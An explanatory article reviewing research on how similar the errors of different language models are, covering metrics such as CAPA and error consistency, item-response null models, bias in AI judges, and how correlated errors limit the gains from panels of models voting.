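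In an example from the paper, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first option is correct for question 1 and the second for question 2.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

1. The observed agreement is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, which is 0.61.
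2. Model 1 gives the right options an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, and model 2 gives them (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55.
3. There is only one distractor per question, so 1/(n − 1) is 1, and the expected agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505.
4. CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

Error consistency for the same pair is 1, because both models favour the right option on question 1 and the wrong one on question 2. Goel and colleagues regard this as an overestimate, but whether it is depends on how the models are used. The higher score is more accurate if each model always gives its most likely answer, since the two will then fail together every time. If they instead sample answers from their probabilities, they will often differ. For the same reason, even a model and its exact copy have a CAPA near 1 only if the model is almost certain of its answers.

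CAPA also works without probabilities by giving the chosen option a probability of 1. For questions without options, such as arithmetic problems, Goel and colleagues suggest assuming that independent models never give the same wrong answer by chance. That is a strong assumption if a common slip, such as forgetting a minus sign, leads many solvers to the same number.

### Judges and their own mistakes

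Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour similar models. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark that covers 14 fields. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key, and the CAPA scores came from the multiple-choice answers.

The correlation between the judges' marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this came from accuracy, since better models earn higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for all nine judges. In an appendix comparing the two metrics, CAPA tracked the marks only slightly better than error consistency did, with an average correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.85.

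Shared mistakes can produce this favouritism even without a preference for a familiar style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that used each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge therefore marked a wrong answer as correct if it had given the same answer, and marked a right answer as wrong if its own was wrong. Judges generally overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, so a judge of this kind cannot reliably identify a model better than itself.

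Goel and colleagues also found that low similarity was useful when they trained larger models on answers supplied by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and the gain. When they controlled for the difference in accuracy within each pair, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained significant. A low score therefore tended to indicate that one model had knowledge the other lacked, though much of the raw correlation reflected differences in accuracy.

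### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues next sorted 130 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with the others in its group, except those from the same developer. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the more accurate models had higher CAPA scores. If the trend continues, mistakes will become harder for people to spot, and AI reviewers will also become less likely to catch them.

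The cause of the trend is unclear. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to prevent it. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Researchers disagree, though, about whether a fair baseline should allow for difficulty.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reached a similar conclusion with more models and a simpler metric, error agreement. This is how often two models choose the same option on questions they both get wrong.

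| Source | Models | Questions per model | Average error agreement | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair exceeded the random rate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. That result would be very hard to explain without a common origin. A buyer would want a metric to detect this kind of undisclosed overlap.

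The study then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair affected error agreement, holding the others constant. On Helm, coming from the same company raised error agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13.5 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, the same difference in accuracy added 5, and a shared architecture added 7.6. A buyer who chose the best model from each of several companies could thus lose much of the independence gained by mixing suppliers, because more accurate models tend to agree more when they err.

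The study also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random. Some of those rejections were presumably deserved, since accurate assessors should agree that an unsuitable applicant is unsuitable. When the simulation limited each firm to one hire, firms did best with the latest models, which were more correlated than a random selection but also more accurate.

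Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier. The judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, and the newest models in the résumé test included Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. Tieman and Markou tested later models, including some of the GPT-5.6 generation. Pairs of these models still shared more wrong answers than expected by chance, but that does not establish whether this overlap still rises with accuracy.

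### When one wrong answer attracts everyone

The random rates in the table above assume that every distractor is equally tempting, but test writers make some more tempting than others. If most people who miss a question choose the same wrong option, two unrelated models that miss it will probably choose that option too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges this limitation in its own metric and in CAPA, and adds that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right.

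Weak models make many errors on ordinary questions, where their guesses scatter. Strong models make fewer errors, and these may be concentrated on questions with one very plausible wrong answer. Error agreement would then rise with accuracy even if the models had become no more alike in other ways, which could account for some of the apparent convergence.

Wrong answers in the Colombian law study matched 87% of the time, far above the one-third expected if they were spread evenly across the wrong options. The paper does not explain how questions that only one model missed were counted. If they were counted as full agreement, the true figure is somewhat lower.

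A rate that high would give unrelated models a positive CAPA. Suppose two models with 70% accuracy miss questions independently, but choose the same distractor on 87% of the questions they both miss. They give the same answer on 49% + 0.87 × 9% = 56.8% of the test. CAPA's chance agreement is 52%, so their score is 0.10 instead of 0. The score would be 0.27 if both models had 40% accuracy, but only 0.03 at 90%, because models that accurate seldom err together. The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options is therefore particularly poor on hard tests. Error consistency would be 0 in all three cases because it doesn't take into account which wrong option a model picks. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a shared misconception from two separate mistakes.

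### Joint failure and error agreement

Tieman and Markou's measure of shared errors keeps the distinction between wrong answers but estimates the chance level from data. It starts from the cases in which at least one model is wrong, because the purpose of a second model is to expose the first one's errors. The share of those cases in which both models give the same wrong answer splits exactly into two parts:

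shared wrong answers = joint failure × error agreement

Joint failure is how often both models are wrong on questions where at least one is. Error agreement is how often they give the same wrong answer on questions where both are wrong. In the example, at least one of A and D is wrong on 375 questions, and both are wrong on 225, always with the same answer. Joint failure is therefore 60% and error agreement is 100%, so their product is 60%. For A and the independent model C, joint failure is 90 / 510, or 18%, and error agreement is a third, so the product is about 6%.

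Tieman and Markou had each model answer every question five times and compared all 25 pairings of answers, so a model that wavers between two options contributes both. The chance level is

expected = e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂) × h

where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates. The fraction is the joint failure of two independent models, and h is the probability that two wrong answers match. To estimate h, Tieman and Markou use the wrong answers of the other 36 models in their study. If those models give 30 wrong answers to a question, 27 of them the same and the other three alike, two drawn at random will match 81% of the time. They average this probability over the questions and then apply the same correction as before, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). With this baseline, the two unrelated models that kept falling for the same distractor would score 0.

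The table adds a model E, which misses exactly the questions A misses but always picks a different distractor. The CAPA figures are calculated as if each model assigned probability 1 to its chosen answer.

| Second model | Raw disagreement with A | Error consistency | CAPA | Joint failure | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, an exact copy of A | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| B, altered on 150 questions A gets right | 15% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 67% | 100% |
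| D, a partly different model | 15% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 60% | 100% |
| E, same questions missed, other distractors | 30% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 100% | 0% |
| C, an independent model | 48% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18% | 33% |

Model E is useless for correcting A, because it never has the right answer when A is wrong. It could still help detect A's errors, since it disagrees with A on every question A gets wrong. In a larger panel, it would also split the vote for A's wrong answers, which might let a correct minority win. CAPA reduces all this to a score of 0.38, whereas the two separate figures show a buyer which kind of difference the model offers.

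In Tieman and Markou's main analysis, the compression score from the previous section, which compares the structure of two models' texts, had a partial correlation of −0.200 with joint failure and −0.141 with error agreement. Models that wrote differently were somewhat less likely to fail on the same questions, or to give the same wrong answer when they did.

On real benchmarks, the choice of baseline changed the scores more than it changed the ranking of pairs. Tieman and Markou found that the wrong answers of two different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread across the wrong options would imply, so CAPA generally gave higher scores than their own measure. But on the eight benchmarks with fixed options, the two metrics ranked pairs almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 1.00. Either metric can therefore be used to find the least similar pair on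 a list. The baseline matters more for judging whether a pair is independent, because that depends on where the baseline sets zero.

An empirical baseline can also subtract too much. The other models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading or because they all learned the same falsehood from similar training data, and their answers alone can't distinguish the two. If every model on the market had learned the same error, a pair that shared it would look no more alike than chance predicts. The score therefore measures whether two models are unusually similar for their population. It doesn't measure how often they will fail together, which affects a buyer whatever the cause.

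### Few errors and unequal accuracy

All these metrics depend on the models making errors. If both models answer everything correctly, error consistency is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. If only one model is perfect, the score is always 0, whatever the other's accuracy.

Scores are also unreliable when models make few errors. On a test of 400 questions, two models with 90% accuracy make 40 errors each, and would share about four if their errors were independent. A few more or fewer shared errors can change the score considerably. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, simulated pairs of models with a true score of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 questions. With few questions and accuracies near 0% or 100%, the estimates also tended to be too low, which would make strong models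 look more independent than they are.

Klein and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every score. To get one, a researcher draws a new set of questions at random from the original test, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When they applied this to earlier comparisons of 52 vision models with people, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models were too small to be statistically significant. A buyer who picks the lowest-scoring pair from a long list may therefore be choosing a pair that scored low partly by chance, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

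Harder tests produce more errors, but they don't remove the effect of unequal accuracy. Two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ can both be right or both be wrong on at most a share 1 − |a₁ − a₂| of the questions, which limits their error consistency. Suppose a strong model has 95% accuracy, and a reviewer with 60% accuracy makes all of the strong model's mistakes and many of its own. They agree on 65% of the questions, compared with 59% expected by chance, so their error consistency is (0.65 − 0.59) / 0.41 = 0.15. That is close to the 0 expected of independent models, even though the reviewer would never correct any of the strong model's errors. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the metric "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it", and Klein and colleagues advise comparing models of similar accuracy where possible.

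A supplier can also exploit this weakness to lower the score. In the table above, the altered B makes all of A's mistakes and 150 more, and the extra errors alone lower its error consistency from 1 to 0.69, close to model D's 0.64. A buyer can tell the two apart by counting the questions that A gets wrong and the other model gets right. There are 75 for D and none for the altered B.

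## Whether any similarity score is objective

Chance-adjusted metrics subtract the agreement that independent models would show anyway. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that calculating this agreement requires two choices. One is the null model, a statistical description of how the models would answer if they were independent. The other is the population of models and questions being compared. Different defensible choices can make the same models appear to have a lot of monoculture (excessive agreement) or almost none.

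The criticism comes from people who helped build the field. Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, whose results the new paper re-examines, and Raghavan, with Kleinberg, developed the model of competing hiring firms.

### One pair, three baselines

Suppose models F and G each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 175 questions are missed by both. A null model based only on accuracy, like those behind error consistency and CAPA, predicts 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 shared misses. F and G have 85 more than that, and their error consistency is 0.40.

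Half the questions are easy, though, and half are hard. F and G each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Independent models with those error rates would both miss 5 easy questions and 125 hard ones, so the excess falls to 45.

Half of the hard questions are about law and half are about history. The two subjects are equally hard for most models, but F and G each miss 80% of the law questions and 20% of the history questions. Two independent models with the same error rates would both miss 160 law questions, 10 history questions and 5 easy ones, for a total of 175, so the excess is now zero.

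| What the null model allows for | Expected shared errors | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 85 |
| Accuracy and difficulty | 130 | 45 |
| Accuracy, difficulty and strength by subject | 175 | 0 |

All three calculations are correct, but the appropriate one depends on why both models are bad at law. If F and G were trained on the same text and it contained little law, their shared weakness is the kind of dependence a similarity metric should detect. If their developers neglected law for unrelated reasons, the shared weakness is closer to a coincidence. It is impossible to tell which happened from the models' answers alone. Either way, a buyer who pairs F with G gets no correction on 175 of the 1,000 questions.

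### Item response theory

To include difficulty in the null model, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. It takes a table of right and wrong answers and estimates the abilities of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. Each model has an ability, θ. Each question, or item, has a difficulty, d, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a right answer is

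P(right) = Φ(aθ + d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. In this version of the formula, a higher d means an easier question, despite the name.

On a question with a = 1 and d = 0.5, a strong model with an ability of 0.5 has an 84% chance of being right, and a weak one with an ability of −0.5 has a 50% chance. On a harder question, with d = −1, their chances drop to 31% and 7%. The gap between them also depends on the question's discrimination, a. If d = 0 and a = 2, the chances are 84% and 16%, but if a = 0.2, they are 54% and 46%, and the answers are weak evidence of which model is better.

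The null model assumes that the models err independently once these values are fixed. To test this, Jo and colleagues count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, then subtract the predicted probability to get a residual. A model with an 84% chance of answering correctly has a residual of 0.16 if it succeeds and −0.84 if it fails. If two models both fail questions that both were likely to get right, they have large negative residuals on the same questions. Jo and colleagues measure excess agreement as the correlation between the two models' residuals over the whole test.

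### Adding difficulty shrinks the correlations

Jo and colleagues applied this method to the two leaderboards from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Their data covered 72 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, and 451 models and 11,994 questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They compared four null models:

- the one from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in which wrong answers fall evenly on the distractors
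- the one behind CAPA
- an item response model with the same difficulty for every question
- a full item response model, in which difficulty varies

Every answer option was treated as a separate item to record which wrong answers the models chose, which turned the Helm questions into 56,168 items. A model is correct on a wrong option if it does not choose it. A tempting wrong option therefore counts as a difficult item, and the full statistical model accounts for that difficulty.

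The correlations were much weaker with the full item response model, which lets difficulty vary, than with the other three measures, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The item response model without varying difficulty gave slightly higher correlations than the two older metrics, so the drop came from accounting for difficulty and not from the change of method. Jo and colleagues found similar results when they treated each question as a single item.

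However, the method guarantees part of this drop. The fitting procedure adjusts each question's difficulty until the predicted number of right answers roughly matches the actual number, so the residuals for that question sum to nearly zero across the models. The average correlation over all pairs therefore has to be close to zero or slightly negative, even if all the models are closely related. The analysis can show which pairs are more alike than the average pair, but not that the average pair is independent.

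### The same models in a different population

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the full item response model and changed the population. When they fitted it only to the OpenAI models on Helm, the correlations between those models were little more than noise, although the models probably share much of their design and training. As they added models from other developers, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared, even though the OpenAI models and their answers had not changed.

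Jo and colleagues repeated the test with 57 simpler models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. These were 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, 15 small neural networks and two logistic regressions. The forests looked unrelated when analyzed alone. Their correlation emerged as they were joined by the other types, and then by 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random, with an average accuracy of about 70%.

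Nobody knows a question's true difficulty, so the procedure infers it from how many models in the table get the question wrong. If the models are nearly identical, they get almost every question all right or all wrong, and the procedure labels the questions very easy or very hard. Those labels account for the agreement and leave none to attribute to the models' similarity, so monoculture is hardest to measure when the models are most alike. Once the table includes models that can answer some of the questions that all the OpenAI models miss, those questions no longer look hard for everyone, and the shared errors become visible.

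When models or questions are too similar, many different sets of abilities and difficulties fit the data almost equally well. Jo and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how far apart those sets can be. The bound is proportional to 1/√h, where h is the variety of the models and questions along the dimension where they vary least, so cutting h to a quarter doubles the bound.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) makes a related point about a population of one model. The model's errors reflect both the difficulty of the questions and its own weaknesses and biases, and its answers alone are not enough to separate the two.

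The correlations on Helm may be weak because the models are nearly independent after accounting for difficulty, or because the models are so alike that the method wrongly counts their shared weaknesses as difficulty.

### A null model that explains everything

According to another theorem in the paper, a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of agreement. In the earlier example, model A and its exact copy B get the same 700 of 1,000 questions right and miss the other 300. A flexible null model can divide these questions into two types, giving each model a 100% chance of being right on the first 700 and a 0% chance on the other 300. Within each type, knowing A's result doesn't help predict B's, because B's result was already certain. By the formal definition, A and B are independent given the type of question, and the excess agreement is zero.

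The same trick works for any two models, using four types of question: those both models answer correctly, those only the first does, those only the second does, and those neither does. For m models, 2ᵐ types are always enough.

No serious analyst would use a null model that simply restates the results, but less extreme null models also remove some of the correlation between AI models. Jo and colleagues gave each AI model several abilities instead of one, much as a student might have separate abilities in algebra and geometry. As they raised the number of abilities from 1 to 64, the residual correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that a null model is right.

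*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how measured similarity depends on what the analyst holds fixed. For Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities, repeated answers from the same model were independent when each question's average error was held fixed, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But across questions, the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.827, or between 0.64 and 0.67 with measures less sensitive to extreme cases. An analyst could truthfully call the answers independent given the question, yet averaging many of them would remove only the scatter and not the shared error.

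### Choosing a baseline to get a result

Jo and colleagues write about analysts acting in good faith, but their results also matter to a buyer who gets similarity scores from a seller. Whoever chooses the null model or the population can make a correlation disappear without changing any of the AI models. This is the easiest way to manufacture diversity, since the seller doesn't even have to paraphrase an answer.

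A supplier might sell five copies of one model, each altered to make a few random errors of its own. If the supplier fits an item response model to those five alone, the questions that all five miss will look hard, and the residual correlations will be near zero or negative. Alternatively, the supplier could fit a broad population of models but add ability parameters for each one until the correlations shrink. In both cases, the data would be real and the method standard, and a buyer who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake.

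The choice of population can also make models look more alike. A competitor who wanted to discredit the five models could add random-answering models to the comparison, as Jo and colleagues did for a legitimate purpose in the income experiment. A supplier could also manipulate the score by padding the test with easy questions.

A buyer can limit this by fixing the null model and the population before seeing results, and by including models from outside the supplier's range. It would also help to include two models known to be related, such as a model and a lightly retrained version of it. If the method shows no correlation between those two, a low score for the supplier's models is little evidence that they differ.

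### Reporting more than one baseline

Jo and colleagues propose making these choices openly. Analysts should justify the models and questions they include, then pick a set of reasonable null models based on a theory of how models behave, not on which one fits best. In particular, they should say which causes of agreement the null model may explain away. They should report results for every null model in the set. If the results agree, the conclusion is sound; otherwise, the analyst should look for the reason.

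These guidelines make manipulation easier to spot, but they do not prevent it. A supplier can still offer a theory that favours its own models, and the buyer will need enough expertise to challenge it.

Jo and colleagues followed their own advice and fitted a null model with two abilities to each leaderboard to find out why their earlier results conflicted. On Helm, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely tracked overall accuracy. This could mean that the models differ only in general ability, or that they are too alike for other differences to show. Jo and colleagues are cautious and suggest that Helm needs more variety, partly because, they say, all its models are closed-source. But their description of the data also mentions open-weight models, which weakens that reason.

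The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. Differences in strength between subjects did not explain the clusters. The models' origins explained them better, since models from the same contributors, families or development pipelines tended to fall together. Jo and colleagues decided that a null model should not explain away agreement due to shared origins, because such agreement is part of what a test for monoculture is supposed to find. They concluded that this leaderboard contains some monoculture. Although they argue that the measurement is subjective, some conclusions are still better than others, because evidence from outside the answers, such as who built a model, can favour one baseline over another.

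### Dependence beyond difficulty

Goel and colleagues had already considered difficulty, measuring it by the share of 130 models that answered a question correctly. CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so they called difficulty "not a significant confounder" for the trend of better models making more similar mistakes.

This check answers only part of the objection. It concerns the rise in similarity with accuracy, whereas Jo and colleagues ask how much similarity remains at any level of accuracy once the null model includes difficulty. Grouping questions by difficulty also doesn't control for tempting distractors, which can raise CAPA among equally hard questions.

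Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, built both factors into the null model. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 questions about biology and psychology. For each pair, they defined a question's difficulty, d, as the share of the other 16 models that missed it. Leaving out the pair being tested stops its own shared errors from making a question look hard. They then estimated how often each model in the pair misses questions of that difficulty, p₁(d) and p₂(d), and calculated

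index = average over questions of (1 − d)ʷ × [both wrong − p₁(d) × p₂(d)]

where "both wrong" is 1 if both models miss the question and 0 otherwise. Here d runs from 0 for a question that none of the others miss to 1 for one that they all miss, so the first factor gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. If w is 1, and each model has a 10% chance of missing a question that a fifth of the others miss, a joint failure contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.79 to the average.

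Much like Tieman and Markou's baseline, a second index measures whether the two models choose the same wrong answer more often than the other models' rate of choosing it would predict. The index gives more weight to questions on which a match is unlikely.

Even after a correction for the number of pairs tested, some pairs still shared significantly more errors than expected. Two closely related Llama models had the highest score on the first index, but four of the ten highest-scoring pairs combined a Llama model with one from Alibaba's Qwen family. On the second index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.0525, about the same as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 0.0523. Question difficulty and tempting wrong answers, at least as estimated from this population of models, do not account for all the overlap.

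Kuai and colleagues also compared the scores with the behaviour of three AI judges on other questions. Judges more often approved wrong answers from models with which they had higher similarity scores, with correlations of 0.508 for the first index and 0.520 for the second. The correlation for a measure much like Jo and colleagues' residual correlation was only 0.151, which could be due to chance. A low residual correlation is therefore weak evidence that one model can safely judge another.

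But Kuai and colleagues' result also depends on how the analyst chooses to weight the questions. With equal weight on all questions (w = 0), the first index's correlation with judge bias fell to 0.289. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the correlation was significant at only one of the six values of w they tried, w = 1. A difficulty estimate based on 16 models is also imprecise, so some of the remaining overlap may still be due to hard questions.

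*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoids estimating a question's difficulty from the models by measuring how much people disagree about the answer. In its main test, 100 people labeled each question. The model panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points less than the study predicted for independent judges. Difficulty explained 6.8% of that shortfall when the study divided the questions into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten levels. Across all its datasets, at least 66% of the shortfall remained unexplained, and a permutation test within difficulty levels also rejected difficulty as the sole cause.

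Weaknesses that the models share cannot distort a human measure of question difficulty. But some questions may be hard for any language model and easy for people, and a similarity score that relies on the human measure would count the resulting errors as dependence between the models.

### What remains in dispute

Difficulty explains most of the apparent correlation when researchers estimate difficulty from the models, but little of the shortfall when they estimate it from people. The tasks and measures differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they reflect a disagreement about what difficulty is. If every model misses a question that most people would get right, the question counts as hard under a model-based estimate and as a shared blind spot under a human-based one.

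The same disagreement arises over wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the matching wrong answers it found to "shared misconceptions", but an analyst whose null model accounted for each option's appeal would report little excess agreement.

A buyer can count joint failures without resolving any of this, because the count needs no null model. But the count depends on the questions, and the cause of the failures matters for predicting how often the models will fail together on other tasks. Two models that fail together only because a test is hard should do so less often on easier work. If they share a gap in their training, the overlap may persist wherever that gap matters, including on questions that are easy for other models.

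Researchers do not yet have a null model for free text. Jo and colleagues suggest converting answers into embeddings and testing whether the embeddings are independent given factors such as topic and style, but they say it is unclear how to specify those factors.

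## Judging the group by whether it fails together

People add models to a group to reduce errors. The most direct test is to run the whole group on questions with known answers and count the errors that remain.

A panel's accuracy means little without a baseline. One useful baseline is the accuracy the same models would reach if they erred independently, because the gap between the two shows how much accuracy the panel loses to shared errors. Another is the accuracy of the best single model, since a buyer could use it instead of the panel.

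### The Condorcet jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: there are two options, and the voters are equally accurate, better than chance and independent. Under these assumptions, a majority vote is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

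If three independent voters each have accuracy p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 70%, the majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90.1% of the time. Three copies of one model stay at 70% because they always vote together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, proved that under a standard model of correlated votes, the accuracy of three voters falls steadily from 78.4% to 70% as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.39, it is about 72%.

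The theorem also works in reverse. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

Visible disagreement does not mean that a panel is failing. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that 20 independent advisers, each 90% accurate, give a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, even though at least two of them dissent in about 61% of cases.

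### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as a given panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the correlation between two models' errors (ρ in the first section's formula), averaged over all pairs. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people sampled from the same household or street tend to give similar answers. The average of k independent votes has 1/k the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ, and the formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

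For nine judges with φ = 0.391:

1. (9 − 1) × 0.391 = 3.128
2. 1 + 3.128 = 4.128
3. 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

More judges with the same φ would add very little, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on the same kinds of question and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

Correlation also sets a floor under the error rate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assumed that each right or wrong answer depends on a hidden score, and that every pair of models' scores has the same correlation, r. However many models vote, and however cleverly someone combines the votes, the error rate cannot fall below

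Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve from the previous section. In their experiment with medical questions, r averaged 0.55. With that value and an accuracy of 70%, the floor is about 24%, compared with 30% for one model.

### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 questions, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked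 the better of two chatbot answers.

To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label, depending on which label was correct. He did this separately for three levels of difficulty, set by how much the annotators disagreed. He then simulated 10,000 independent votes on every question. The Condorcet shortfall is the gap between the simulated and real accuracy.

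| Dataset | φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 6.8 |

The permutation test from the previous section checked whether hard questions alone could explain the correlation. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which preserved the judge's error rate but broke any link with the other judges. In 10,000 shuffles of the MNLI results, φ averaged 0.060 and never reached 0.391.

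All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI questions and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimity was still a useful sign of correctness, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the judges disagreed.

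Some of these errors are debatable because the human annotators were themselves divided. Of the 51 questions that every judge missed, 36 came from the third of questions on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

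Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families, and about 0.44 between the two OpenAI models and between the two Llama models. The three most correlated pairs were all between families: Claude with Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.564). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the count fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to miss the same hard questions.

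Changing the prompt or settings made no difference or made things worse. The count was 2.17 with a reworded prompt, 2.15 with the labels in reverse order and 2.17 at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli did not test personas, which a later section covers.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not recover much of the shortfall either. Inferring each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, or weighting judges by their measured accuracy, recovered at most 11% of it on any dataset. Weighting judges by their correlations recovered 21% on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

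### Does the vote beat the best member?

Kohli's panel beat its best judge on only one of the four datasets, and that 0.2-point lead was within the margin of error. Other studies have found similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than the best judge alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that 30 numerical estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. None of the 4,928 mixed teams in that study was significantly better than the best single-model team.

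Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open-weight models the same yes-or-no or true-or-false questions 25 times each, giving 125 votes per question. They tried five ways of choosing an answer, including majority vote, weighting by the models' stated confidence, and picking the answer that got more votes than the models had predicted. None was consistently better than taking a single answer. On 35 expert-level questions, where the models did far worse than chance, voting sometimes lowered accuracy further, from 11.7% for one model's individual answers to 8.7% for its majority answers. The other three tests had 100 questions each, too few to detect a gain of a few points, so the study is better evidence that voting is unreliable than that it never helps.

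Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models' answers correlate when there is no correct answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this, but agreement on random strings does not establish that the same tendency causes errors on real questions.

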